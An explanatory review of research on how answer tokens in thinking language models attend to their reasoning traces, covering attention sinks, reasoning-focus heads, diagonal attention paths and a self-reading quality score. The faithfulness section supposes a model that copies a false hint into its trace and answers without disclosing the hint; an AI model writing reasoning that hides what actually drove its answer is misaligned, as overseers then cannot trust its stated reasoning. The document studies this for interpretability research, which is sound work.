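# What attention from answer to reasoning trace shows about how thinking language models use their reasoning

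## Reasoning traces, answer tokens and attention weights

A thinking model is a language model that writes out its reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before it gives an answer. On hard problems, the trace can run to thousands of words. Researchers disagree about how accurately the trace shows how the model reached its answer, though readers tend to take it as a record of that process.

One way to study how a model uses its reasoning trace is to record what happens inside the model while it writes the answer. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks in which a mechanism called attention links each new word to the words before it. Attention uses numerical weights, which anyone who has the model can record. For each word of the answer, the weights indicate which parts of the trace the model is drawing information from. *From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and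 colleagues, 2025) and *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) study these weights most directly. Both found that attention tends to move along the trace from beginning to end as the model writes the answer, though it is much harder to say what this movement means than to show that it occurs.

Zhang and colleagues write "large reasoning model" for the systems that Chen and colleagues call "thinking LLMs". "Chain of thought" is an older and wider term that also covers the step-by-step text an ordinary language model writes when a user asks for it.

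### The layout of a response

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) counts OpenAI's o1, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 among the thinking models. DeepSeek-R1 matters most here because its developer released the model and described how it was made. The model has to put its reasoning between an opening and a closing "think" tag and its answer after them (DeepSeek-AI, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). An early version, R1-Zero, learned this through a reward with two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final answer and one for tags in the right places. Neither part checked the content of the reasoning. Later stages also rewarded some features of the text, such as keeping the trace in one language, but training still rewarded a trace that led to the right answer whether or not it described the model's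 computation accurately.

A short problem from *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows the layout. The wording of the trace and answer below is illustrative.

| Segment | Content |
|---|---|
| Start marker | A single token that opens the sequence |
| Question | What is the perimeter of a right triangle with legs 5 cm and 12 cm? |
| Opening think tag | Marks the start of the reasoning |
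| Reasoning trace | I need the third side. 25 + 144 = 169, so the hypotenuse is 13. Wait, check: 13 × 13 = 169, yes. The perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30. |
| Closing think tag | Marks the end of the reasoning |
| Answer | The hypotenuse is 13 cm, so the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm. |

Zhang and colleagues divide the sequence into the same six segments, but they call the whole sequence the "prompt". The answer mostly repeats what the trace already contains. A reader cannot tell from the text whether the model took the 30 from its trace or worked it out again from the question, and it could have done either. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a mode in which the think tags are empty and the model answers straight away.

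### How a head computes its weights

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Each token has a vector, a long list of numbers that at first represents only that token. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and in each layer an attention block and a feedforward block add their outputs to it. This running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets each layer use what earlier layers have added.

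A feedforward block works on one position at a time. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that only attention moves information between positions. Anything the trace contributes to an answer token must therefore come through attention, but it can come indirectly. For example, attention can move a number from the trace to an early answer token, and then from that token to a later one.

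Each attention block contains several heads, which work in parallel and add their results together. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the steps. For a token at position *i*, the head turns the vector at *i* into a query, and the vector at every position *j* up to and including *i* into a key. The dot product of the query and a key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension *d*, is the score for that position. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

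$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{w \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_w / \sqrt{d})}$$

The weights are all positive and sum to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 at three positions give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Positions after *i* get no weight.

The head also computes a value vector for each position. It multiplies each vector by that position's weight, sums the products and, after another matrix multiplication, adds the result to the residual stream at position *i*. The weights determine where information comes from, while the value vectors determine what information arrives. Elhage and colleagues stress that these operations are separable, which is one reason a large weight need not mean a large influence.

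### The matrix from answer to trace

To collect the weights, a researcher runs the question and the finished response through the model again and records the attention weights of every head. Many of these weights link tokens within the question or within the trace, but the relevant ones run from the answer back to the trace. In Chen and colleagues' notation, they form a matrix *P* with *A* rows, one for each answer token, and *T* columns, one for each trace token. The entry $P_{ij}$ is the weight from answer token *i* to trace token *j*.

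Every head has its own *P*, and a large model has hundreds or thousands of heads, so an analyst has to average them or choose among them. Zhang and colleagues average over all layers and heads to get an overall figure. They then examine each head separately and find that some mid-layer heads, which they call reasoning-focus heads, give the trace an unusually large share of attention. Chen and colleagues concentrate on the middle-to-late layers.

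A row of *P* sums to less than 1, because the answer token also places weight on the start marker, the question, the tags and the answer so far. Chen and colleagues often divide each row by its own total:

$$\tilde{P}_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}}{\sum_{k=1}^{T} P_{ik} + \varepsilon}$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. After this row normalisation, each answer token has a full distribution over the trace, which makes it easy to compute measures such as the average position the token attends to (its attention centroid).

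Normalising the weights within the trace preserves where an answer token's attention falls but discards how much of it the trace receives in total. In a trace of three tokens, for example, one answer token might give them weights of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.15, which is 60 percent of its attention, while another gives them 0.010, 0.005 and 0.005, or 2 percent. After normalisation both rows become 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, so a heatmap would show two identical stripes even though the second token hardly attends to the trace.

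Chen and colleagues return to the raw *P* to measure how much attention particular passages receive. *Counting on Thinking* (2026), which instead examines attention from the trace to material in the question, follows the safer practice of presenting both normalised heatmaps and bars that show each category's share of total attention.

### Attention sinks

Much of the attention missing from the rows of *P* tends to go to the first token of the sequence. In most transformers, this token receives a large weight from later tokens, whatever the text is about. Xiao and colleagues (2023) named such tokens "attention sinks" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They averaged over 256 sequences of 4,096 tokens and found that, outside the bottom two layers, the last token often placed more than half of its attention on the first. Barbero and colleagues put the figure at almost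 80 percent for a typical prompt in the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters.

The softmax function partly explains this. It makes a head's attention weights sum to 1, even when nothing in the text is relevant to the head's function. A sink can take the remaining weight with little effect on the head's output. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that the first token has an unusually small value vector, so a large weight on it adds little to the residual stream. Its key is also small, but the token still gets a high score because the key lies at a small angle to the queries.

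Barbero and colleagues show this arrangement in one head of Gemma 7B, a Google model. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to the first token and does almost nothing, which they call an "approximate no-op". They argue that sinks are useful because they keep information from different positions from blending as it passes through the layers. To support this, they changed one word of a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and compared runs with and without the first token. The change disturbed the model's other representations far more when the first token was missing.

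The sink may not be empty. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites a recent analysis in which the sink encodes global information that affects the output. Whether or not it is empty, the sink makes normalised maps harder to interpret, because it lies outside the trace and normalisation removes it from view. A head that puts 95 percent of its weight on the first token may be close to idle, but after normalisation the remaining 5 percent can still form a clear pattern. Zhang and colleagues found noticeable sinks in all three models whose attention they analysed.

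### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Barez and colleagues alter the triangle problem by adding the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the question. Suppose a model then copies the wrong sum into its trace and answers 32 cm without mentioning the hint.

The answer quite possibly attends to the trace, since some heads are likely to place weight on the "32" in the trace when the model writes "32" in the answer. Researchers can use attention weights to determine whether it does, provided they look at raw totals as well as normalised rows.

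Attention recorded in a single run cannot show whether the answer *depends* on the trace, because that requires knowing what would have happened if the trace had been different. An experimenter has to change something, for example by replacing the 32 in the trace with 30, leaving the question unchanged, and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. Another option is activation patching, which replaces the model's internal vectors with vectors from a different run. Zhang and colleagues turned to patching after their attention analysis because "strong attention alone does not guarantee functional dependence".

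*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes between sufficient and necessary traces. A trace is sufficient if the question adds no further information about the answer once the trace is known, and necessary if the model uses it. A trace that ends in "32 cm" is enough to predict the answer, but the model could still have taken the 32 directly from the hint.

Whether an attention pattern goes with correct answers is a separate question, and answering it takes a large set of scored responses. Chen and colleagues had three annotators judge whether each solution showed the orderly pattern, then compared those judgements with whether the answers were right. Such a comparison can show that the pattern predicts correctness, but not whether it contributes to correctness, because an easy problem could produce both a tidy trace and a right answer. The association also doesn't guarantee that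 any particular answer is right. The answer "32 cm" is wrong even if its attention runs neatly along the trace.

Then there is faithfulness, the degree to which a written trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. In the hint case the trace is unfaithful even if the answer attends to it and depends on it, because the hint caused the 32 and the trace leaves the hint out. Barez and colleagues break faithfulness into four requirements:

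- Causal relevance: each step matters, so that replacing it with its negation would change the answer.
- Causal dependence: the conclusion rests on the stated steps and not on some ulterior factor.
- Completeness: the trace discloses all the critical causes, though not every internal operation.
- Soundness: the reasoning is correct by the usual standards.

Soundness does not fit well in this list, because a trace can accurately report a bad inference. Barez and colleagues concede that soundness is not a strict requirement, but they then treat all four conditions as jointly necessary. It seems better to allow that a faithful trace can contain unsound reasoning.

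Testing faithfulness requires some independent knowledge of what caused the answer. In a hint test, the experimenter supplies a cause and checks whether the trace mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes other tests, which cut the trace short, insert mistakes or paraphrase it. These mainly measure how much the answer depends on the trace, and Zhang and colleagues note the objection that they assess a model's self-consistency rather than its faithfulness. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) observes that such tests usually evaluate a whole response or model rather than single steps, whereas attention weights are specific to single tokens. The same paper cites a proposal to treat the trace as an "externalized computational state", closer to working storage than to an explanation. On that view, a trace could be essential to the answer and still explain it poorly.

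### Why the direct evidence comes from small open models

Attention weights exist only inside the model, so researchers cannot record them when they can reach the model only through a company's online service. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) explains that a closed model gives researchers text and occasionally output probabilities, while a model with published weights also gives them access to its internal states. Many closed thinking models also withhold the raw trace. *Leaky Thoughts* (2025), a study of privacy in reasoning traces, used only open models, partly for that reason.

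Size is another obstacle. The full DeepSeek-R1 is open, but it has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at a time. Recording attention also takes a lot of storage: a sequence of 5,000 tokens has about 12.5 million weights per head, or 12.5 billion for a model with a thousand heads. DeepSeek's smaller "distilled" models, which have 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and learned to reason from R1's example, are much easier to study. Zhang and colleagues analysed attention in three of them, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues used the same 7- and 8-billion-parameter models and added a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Because the two studies share two models, their agreement is less independent than it looks.

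It may not extend to larger systems either. On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, Zhang and colleagues found that the trace raised accuracy by about 10 percent in the distilled models but about 5 percent in the full R1. A model that gains less from its trace might also use it differently, which attention maps of small models cannot rule out.

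## Where answer tokens look in the trace

The most detailed map of answer-to-reasoning attention comes from Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft. They studied three distilled models, R1-Llama-8B, R1-Qwen-7B and R1-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek made by further training open Llama and Qwen models. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. For each model, they recorded attention in 100 responses to MATH-500 problems and 100 responses to WildBench, a set of real user requests that includes coding, planning and creative writing.

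These responses came from the team's earlier comparison of answer quality. They did not sort them by correctness, but most of the MATH-500 answers were probably right. All three models scored between 94 and 96 percent when the team repeated the comparison and always took the most probable next token. For the comparison, they threw out any response that hit the 10,000-token limit, lacked the think tags or left its final answer out of the required box. In the first run, this removed 127 of R1-Llama-8B's 500 responses. The maps therefore probably cover few very long traces, and none that broke off before an answer.

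### Attention by segment

Zhang and colleagues added up the attention weight that answer tokens place on each of the six segments, then averaged over all layers and heads. The trace received a substantial share in all three models, though less than the earlier part of the answer. The question received little and the two think tags almost nothing. The start token was still an attention sink after training on R1's reasoning. Results on WildBench were similar but varied more between responses.

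*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that, at the final answer token, an average of 29 percent of attention went to the trace. A test with shuffled traces suggested that most of this attention depended on the trace's position rather than its content.

Segment totals are hard to compare because they grow with segment length. Suppose a question has 100 tokens and its trace has 2,000. If an answer token places 4 percent of its attention on the question and 20 percent on the trace, the trace gets five times as much in total, but each question token gets four times as much as each trace token on average. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the question scores low partly because MATH-500 questions are short and partly because they are further from the answer. The low share doesn't show that the question no longer matters when the model answers. The question can also affect the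 answer indirectly, since the model wrote the trace with the question in its context.

The think tags receive little total attention, so the team infers that they mark boundaries and do not store a summary of the reasoning. The tags' short length is less of a concern for this inference, because the start token is also a single token and still receives noticeable attention. However, averaging over all heads could hide a few that attend strongly to a tag.

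### Attention from the closing think tag

The closing think tag also attends to earlier tokens, and two studies measured which ones. *Think Clearly* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested R1-Qwen-7B on part of MATH-500 and found that the tag often attends to passages that open the reasoning or sum up key conclusions. The tokens that receive little of its attention tend to be grouped in whole passages.

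In *FROST*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made a similar measurement while developing a training method that shortens traces. They had Phi-4-Reasoning, a thinking model from Microsoft, answer one question from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They then split the response into steps and added up the attention each step received at the boundary between the trace and the answer. In layers 30 and 40, a few steps received a lot of attention, many received little and some received almost none. A separate heatmap of the same kind of response showed nearly uniform attention in the shallow layers. Luo and colleagues call the low-attention steps "reasoning outliers" and report that they often consist of checks or repetition.

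The paper describes the measured token inconsistently. The text defines it as the first token of the final answer, but the chart's caption identifies "the final answer token" as the closing think tag. The caption probably gives the position that was recorded. The two descriptions may refer to the same computation, because a transformer predicts each token from the position before it, so attention at the closing tag feeds the prediction of the first token after it.

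Either way, the measurement covers only one position at the boundary, not the whole answer. That position may also come too late to explain how the model reached its result. In one example in the appendix of *FROST*, Phi-4-Reasoning writes its boxed answer, 204, just before the closing tag, so attention from the tag cannot have contributed to that answer.

Luo and colleagues say their measurement differs from that of Choi and colleagues, who they believe looked only for redundancy near the end of thinking. If the caption is right, both teams measured attention from the same token. But Choi and colleagues averaged the weight over the tokens in each step, while Luo and colleagues used totals, which favour long steps.

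Low attention is also an unreliable sign that a step is dispensable. Luo and colleagues trained Phi-4-Reasoning and other models to suppress low-attention steps, then asked three computer science students to review what had disappeared from the traces. The students considered 8 percent of the removals mistaken. These were typically long passages that mostly repeated earlier material but ended with something important, such as a key equation.

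### Reasoning-focus heads

An average over all heads mixes those that attend to the trace with many that attend to the last few words or to the attention sink. Zhang and colleagues therefore ranked the heads in each model by their attention weight from the answer to the trace and selected the top ten. Most of these reasoning-focus heads lie in the middle layers, which other researchers had linked to comprehension and reasoning. The ranking does not depend much on the subject. Eight of the top ten heads on WildBench were also in the top ten on MATH-500, and the other two scored fairly high there.

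A head can also place a large total weight on the trace simply because the trace is long. Head 22 in layer 0 of R1-Llama-8B does this, but it spreads its attention almost evenly over earlier tokens such as punctuation and prepositions. With a question of 100 tokens, a trace of 2,000 and an answer of 200, a head that attended equally to every token would give the trace 87 percent of its attention without favouring any part of it. Zhang and colleagues inspected maps from one early head in each model and saw no structure. They argue that length affects the middle-layer heads less, because those heads show clear patterns within the trace.

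*ATTNPO* (Nie, Ding and colleagues, 2026) avoided the length problem by averaging the attention per token within each step. It tested whether any heads attend more to the steps a solution needs than to redundant ones. The team chose 300 questions that R1-Qwen-1.5B nearly always got right, took one correct response to each and cut its trace into steps at phrases such as "Wait", "First" and "Therefore". Three commercial language models labelled the steps, and the team kept only those all three agreed on.

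Nie and colleagues then paired essential steps with redundant steps from the same trace and scored each head by the share of pairs in which the answer attended more to the essential step. An uninformative head would score about 50 percent. The best head scored 95 percent in R1-Qwen-1.5B and 96 percent in R1-Qwen-7B, while most heads scored 50 percent or less. The team calls the high scorers "Key-Focus Heads" and found them mainly in the middle-to-late layers. The scores barely changed when the team trained the models to write shorter traces, so these heads seem fairly stable.

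| Model | Layers with most reasoning-focus heads (Zhang and colleagues) | Key-Focus Heads used in training (Nie and colleagues), as layer-head |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 8–16 | Not studied |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 14–22 | 22-4, 22-7, 22-22 |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 12–20 | 16-2, 20-9, 23-2 |

The two methods partly agree on which layers matter. If both teams number layers and heads from zero, they may even have both picked out head 2 in layer 16 of R1-Qwen-1.5B, which Zhang and colleagues single out for a case study. The agreement is encouraging because one team ranked heads by total attention and the other by how well they separate kinds of step.

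However, the conditions favoured high scores. The questions were easy, the answers were correct, and the team had removed the ambiguous steps. Before that, the three labelling models agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance) of 0.59 for one model's traces and 0.64 for the other's. Nie and colleagues describe the final solution as a summary that retains only the essential steps, so a head that simply attends to whatever the answer restates would do well on their test.

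Zhang and colleagues also checked whether their reasoning-focus heads were a type that other researchers had already described. Induction heads continue a repeated sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and attending to what came after it. Retrieval heads copy relevant information from a long context. They identified the top ten heads of each type in all three models, using short repetitive texts such as "one two three one two three" for induction and an existing long-context test for retrieval. Few of these heads were also reasoning-focus heads.

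The small overlap is only weak evidence that reasoning-focus heads differ from ordinary copying heads. Each list stops at ten, so a head that ranked eleventh for induction would not count toward the overlap. The induction test also gives high scores for exact repetition over short distances, but an answer often rewords a passage that the model wrote hundreds of tokens earlier.

### The "C is 0" case

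Zhang and colleagues also used a reasoning-focus head to investigate an error. R1-Qwen-1.5B had to simplify 4(3r³ + 5r − 6) − 6(2r³ − r² + 4r) to the form Ar² + Br + C. The correct result is 6r² − 4r − 24, but the model answered 6r² − 4r. Its trace contains "C is 0", which the team considered unjustified by the surrounding text.

Zhang and colleagues looked at where the tokens of that statement attend. This is attention within the trace, not from the answer to the trace. Averaged over all heads, it fell mostly on nearby words and gave little help. Head 2 in layer 16 attended strongly to an earlier sentence, "But 0r^3 is just 0, so we can ignore that", giving it about five times the average weight across heads. They concluded that the model had confused the vanished r³ term with the constant.

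The trace allows a different explanation. The model first expands both brackets correctly and writes down the −24. It then drops the −24 when it combines like terms, writing 0r³ + 6r² − 4r. After that, it remarks that 0r³ is 0, and later that C is 0. "C is 0" is correct for the expression 6r² − 4r. The mistake was dropping the −24 earlier, and attention from the later statement cannot explain that.

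The team's appendix reports that the model wrote "C is 0" even though the reasoning-focus heads were also attending to the correct constant, −24, at that point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a feedforward block may have distorted the information after attention retrieved it. The head was still useful because it pointed to two relevant passages that the average had obscured, but attention alone cannot show which of them, if either, led to the error.

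### Diagonal paths

Zhang and colleagues mapped how attention moves during an answer, using one reasoning-focus head from each model and three MATH-500 problems, for nine maps in all. Positions in the trace run from left to right and positions in the answer from top to bottom. In most of the maps, a bright line slopes down from the top left to the right, which means the head attends to the start of the trace as the answer begins and to later parts as the answer continues.

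Chen and colleagues found the same diagonal on GSM8K in all three of their models. When they averaged the attention maps of 100 correct solutions per model, a softer diagonal remained. The pattern is therefore unlikely to come from a few well-chosen examples, at least for correct answers to easy math problems.

Zhang and colleagues marked every "wait" and "alternatively" in their nine traces because these words often introduce a check or a new approach. Several diagonals end near one of these words. Others continue past the first one, and the team attributes this to checks in the middle of a solution. A diagonal also appears in a trace with none of these words and in one with a great many.

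Some maps have extra lines parallel to the main one, which means that the same stretch of the answer attends to several parts of the trace. These lines often start and end near words such as "wait", and they seem to correspond to a second solution or a check. In one case, the extra line begins where the model wrote "let us double-check", a phrase the team had not marked.

Zhang and colleagues take the endings as a sign that the model is aware that "wait" often follows a finished solution, and the parallel lines as a sign that the heads recognise several solution paths and try to combine them. A simpler explanation for the endings is that the model has finished its solution by the time it writes "wait" and the answer reports only that solution, so the later text is of little use in writing the answer. In traces with many words like "wait", some endings will also fall near such a word by chance.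 The team judged the alignment from the maps and did not estimate how often this would happen.

### Could the diagonal come from restating the solution?

An answer usually presents a solution in the same order as the trace. If each part of the answer attends to the passage it restates, the attention map shows a diagonal, even if the head has no built-in tendency to move forward through the trace. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) documents a simple version of this in Qwen3-8B. When the model copies a span of text, some heads, which the paper calls copy heads, attend from each copied token to the original, producing a short diagonal on the map.

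Restating would also explain the parallel lines. In the triangle problem, the trace gives the hypotenuse as 13, followed by "Wait, check: 13 × 13 = 169". An answer that mentions 13 could attend to both places. When a trace works through a whole solution twice, an answer that presents it once would match both versions and produce two parallel lines.

Under this explanation, the model can still be using the trace, since copying a result from it is one way to use it and may be the most sensible way for a long calculation. But restating a result is simpler than following an argument, and it would look much the same if the model could have produced the answer without the trace and was only keeping its wording consistent.

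Answers that present their content in a different order from the trace would help separate the two possibilities. Suppose an answer gives its result before the derivation. If attention follows whatever the answer is restating, the line should begin near the end of the trace, where the result appears, and then jump back to the start. If the heads move forward through the trace regardless of the answer's wording, the line should remain diagonal. Zhang and colleagues did not group their answers by order of presentation, so their nine maps fit both possibilities.

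## How attention differs between correct and incorrect answers

The diagonal paths described so far come mostly from correct answers to math problems. If the diagonal is related to correctness, it should weaken or vanish in incorrect answers. Chen and colleagues looked for that difference. They call the orderly pattern "benign self-reading" and devised a Self-Reading Quality (SRQ) score to measure it.

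Benign self-reading has two parts. The first is forward drift, in which the attention centroid moves from early to late positions in the trace as the model writes the answer. The second is concentration on semantic anchors, which are passages such as constraints, plans and conclusions that attention keeps returning to.

### The pattern in correct solutions

Chen and colleagues ran R1-Qwen-7B, R1-Llama-8B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking on GSM8K, choosing each token with some randomness. For the attention analysis, they prompted the models to reason concisely, so the traces may have been shorter and tidier than usual.

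The team published single-solution maps from layer 21 of R1-Qwen-7B, layer 22 of R1-Llama-8B and layer 23 of Qwen3-4B-Thinking. *Geometry of Reason* (Noël, 2026) lists 28 layers for Qwen2.5-7B and 32 for Llama-3.1-8B, the model sizes on which R1-Qwen-7B and R1-Llama-8B build, so the first two maps come from about three-quarters and two-thirds of the way up. Zhang and colleagues found most of R1-Llama-8B's reasoning-focus heads in layers 8 to 16, so the map from layer 22 shows that the pattern also appears above those layers.

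One of the team's examples is a geometry problem that R1-Llama-8B solved correctly. The answer begins with the statement that angles A and B are supplementary, and those tokens attend to early parts of the trace, while the tokens of the final result, 160 degrees, attend to late parts. The answer as a whole attends most to passages where the model recalls relevant knowledge or plans its solution. On a heatmap, these anchors appear as bright spots along the diagonal and bright patches away from it.

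The pattern is less regular on MATH500, which has harder problems and longer traces. Chen and colleagues averaged the maps of 40 correct solutions for R1-Llama-8B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking. The diagonal remained, but as a broad band crossed by weaker slanted streaks. They attribute the streaks to the model briefly revisiting reflective passages as it answers.

### Measuring forward drift

The SRQ score combines nine measurements. Three are geometric and depend only on where in the trace attention falls. They start from the row-normalised matrix introduced earlier, in which each answer token's attention to the trace sums to 1. Chen and colleagues give answer token *i* the position $x_i = i/A$ and trace token *j* the position $t_j = j/T$, so that both run from near 0 to 1 whatever the length of the text. The attention centroid of answer token *i* is then

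$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{T} t_j \tilde{P}_{ij}$$

Here is an invented example with a trace of five tokens and an answer of four.

| Answer position | Weight at 0.2 | at 0.4 | at 0.6 | at 0.8 | at 1.0 | Centroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

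The first centroid is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 1.0 = 0.35. The centroids increase from the top of the table to the bottom, which is forward drift.

The first geometric score is the Pearson correlation between answer positions and centroids:

$$\mathrm{SRQ}_{\mathrm{corr}} = \mathrm{corr}(x, y)$$

It equals 1 when the centroid moves forward at a steady rate and −1 when the centroid moves backward at a steady rate. In the example, the value is about 0.99.

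The second score measures how far the centroids lie from the diagonal itself:

$$\mathrm{SRQ}_{\mathrm{diag}} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1}{A}\sum_{i=1}^{A}(y_i - x_i)^2}$$

The four gaps in the example are 0.10, 0.05, 0.13 and 0.15. Their root mean square is about 0.11, which gives a score of about 0.89.

A raw diagonal score of 0.7 is close to what an answer with no preference for any part of the trace would get. An answer that spreads its attention evenly over a long trace has a centroid of 0.5 at every token, so it has no drift. Its diagonal score is still about 0.71, because the root-mean-square distance of the answer positions from 0.5 is only 0.29. Even an answer whose attention moved steadily backward through the trace would score 0.42.

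The correlation has the opposite weakness, since it ignores how far the centroid moves. If the centroid rises steadily from 0.48 to 0.52 over the whole answer, the correlation is 1, though the centroid has hardly moved through the trace. Looking at both scores helps, because this answer's diagonal score would be only about 0.72.

A centroid is also only an average. An answer token has a centroid near 0.5 whether it splits its attention evenly between the first and last lines of the trace, attends to the middle, or attends to everything equally. Readers need the heatmap as well as the centroid plot to distinguish these cases.

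The third geometric score checks for forward movement over short stretches of the answer. For each answer token, Chen and colleagues take the smallest set of trace positions that together hold at least 70 percent of its normalised attention (β = 0.7). They then slide a window of *w* answer tokens along the answer. In each window *k* they correlate the answer positions with the selected trace positions, which gives $r_k$. The score is the share of windows in which this correlation exceeds a threshold τ of 0.4:

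$$\mathrm{SRQ}_{\mathrm{local\_cover}} = \frac{1}{U}\sum_{k=1}^{U}\mathbf{1}(r_k > \tau), \qquad U = A - w + 1$$

In the example, the third answer token keeps the trace positions 0.6 and 0.8, and the fourth keeps 0.8 and 1.0. A window containing these two tokens has a correlation of about 0.71, so the window counts.

The published window size is probably a mistake. The paper sets *w* to 20 percent of the trace's length, although the window moves along the answer. With a trace of 1,000 tokens, the window would cover 200 answer tokens, so it would not fit in an answer of 150 tokens. Twenty percent of the answer's length would make sense, but anyone reproducing the score has to guess the intended size.

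### Scoring the passages that receive attention

The other six measurements are semantic and depend on what the attended passages contain. Chen and colleagues had commercial language models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, label spans of each solution. The labels produce three sets of tokens:

- *G*, good trace tokens, such as constraints and correct intermediate steps
- *B*, bad trace tokens, such as incorrect calculations and misleading branches
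- *K*, key answer tokens, such as the final number

Two of the measurements concern the answer as a whole. For each trace token *j*, the team adds up the raw weight it receives from all answer tokens, $c_j = \sum_i P_{ij}$. The 10 percent of trace tokens with the highest totals (γ = 0.1) form a high-attention set *H*. The scores are the shares of this set's attention that fall on good tokens and on bad tokens:

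$$\mathrm{SRQ}^{\pm}_{\mathrm{think}} = \frac{\sum_{j \in H \cap S} c_j}{\sum_{j \in H} c_j}, \qquad S \in \{G, B\}$$

The plus sign goes with *G* and the minus sign with *B*.

Another two look only at the key answer tokens and average the normalised attention they give to good or bad passages:

$$\mathrm{SRQ}^{\pm}_{\mathrm{ans}} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{i \in K}\sum_{j \in S}\tilde{P}_{ij}, \qquad S \in \{G, B\}$$

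If the fourth answer token in the example is the final number and the last two trace tokens state a correct conclusion, the positive score is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.

The last two concern the edges of the trace, where constraints and conclusions tend to be. The quantities $m_{\mathrm{start}}$ and $m_{\mathrm{end}}$ are the attention on the first and last 5 percent of trace tokens. Even attention would give each edge 0.05. Chen and colleagues set a target 1.6 times as high, $\rho_{\mathrm{tar}} = 0.08$, and measure the distance from it:

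$$\mathrm{SRQ}_{\mathrm{start/end}} = \frac{m_{\mathrm{start/end}} - \rho_{\mathrm{tar}}}{1 - \rho_{\mathrm{tar}}}$$

A value near zero is best. If half of an answer's attention falls on the last 5 percent of the trace, the value is 0.46, which counts as too concentrated. The paper computes these sums from the raw matrix, but the target makes sense only if they are shares of the attention the trace receives.

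To combine the nine measurements, the team rescales each to run from 0 to 1, using its distribution over training solutions, so that 1 is always best. This makes the high baseline of the diagonal score less of a problem, since a raw 0.71 may end up near the bottom of the new scale. They average the geometric scores and the semantic scores separately, then add the two averages with equal weight:

$$\widetilde{\mathrm{SRQ}} = \tilde{s}_{\mathrm{geo}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{sem}}\,\tilde{s}_{\mathrm{sem}}, \qquad \lambda_{\mathrm{sem}} = 1$$

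The semantic half makes the score hard to use as evidence that attention goes with correctness, because the labels already contain information about correctness. For example, two answers could both spread their attention evenly over their traces. The labelling models mark 60 percent of the tokens in the first trace as good and none as bad. The second trace contains a mistake, and they mark 30 percent of its tokens as good and 30 percent as bad. The first answer then gets 0.6 and 0 on the two key-token scores, while the second gets 0.3 and 0.3. The attention is equally even in both cases, so the difference in scores comes entirely from the quality of the traces. A fair test of attention would use only the geometric scores or subtract the score that even attention would give.

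A low SRQ can also reflect a terse answer, because the score is based on an assumption about what a good answer looks like. If a model has worked out the result in its trace and its one-line answer only states that result, it makes sense for the answer to attend to the end of the trace. But an answer that does so throughout has little or no drift, a diagonal score near 0.42 and too much weight on one edge.

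### Three annotators and 300 solutions

The main evidence that the pattern is associated with correct answers comes from human judgements, not the SRQ score. Three annotators judged whether each of 200 randomly chosen GSM8K solutions by R1-Llama-8B showed benign self-reading. The four categories below include only solutions on which all three agreed. Because most of the 200 answers were correct, the team then annotated a second set with 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions.

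| Category | Random set | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with the pattern | 159 | 48 |
| Correct, without the pattern | 12 | 2 |
| Incorrect, with the pattern | 3 | 4 |
| Incorrect, without the pattern | 23 | 46 |
| Annotators disagreed | 3 | 0 |

Two of the three disputed solutions were correct. After excluding the disputed solutions, one can calculate how often correct and incorrect solutions show the pattern, and how often solutions with and without the pattern are correct.

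| Rate | Random set | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions that show the pattern | 93% (159 of 171) | 96% (48 of 50) |
| Incorrect solutions that show the pattern | 12% (3 of 26) | 8% (4 of 50) |
| Solutions with the pattern that are correct | 98% (159 of 162) | 92% (48 of 52) |
| Solutions without the pattern that are correct | 34% (12 of 35) | 4% (2 of 48) |

The association is strong. In both sets the pattern is about eight to twelve times as common in correct solutions as in incorrect ones.

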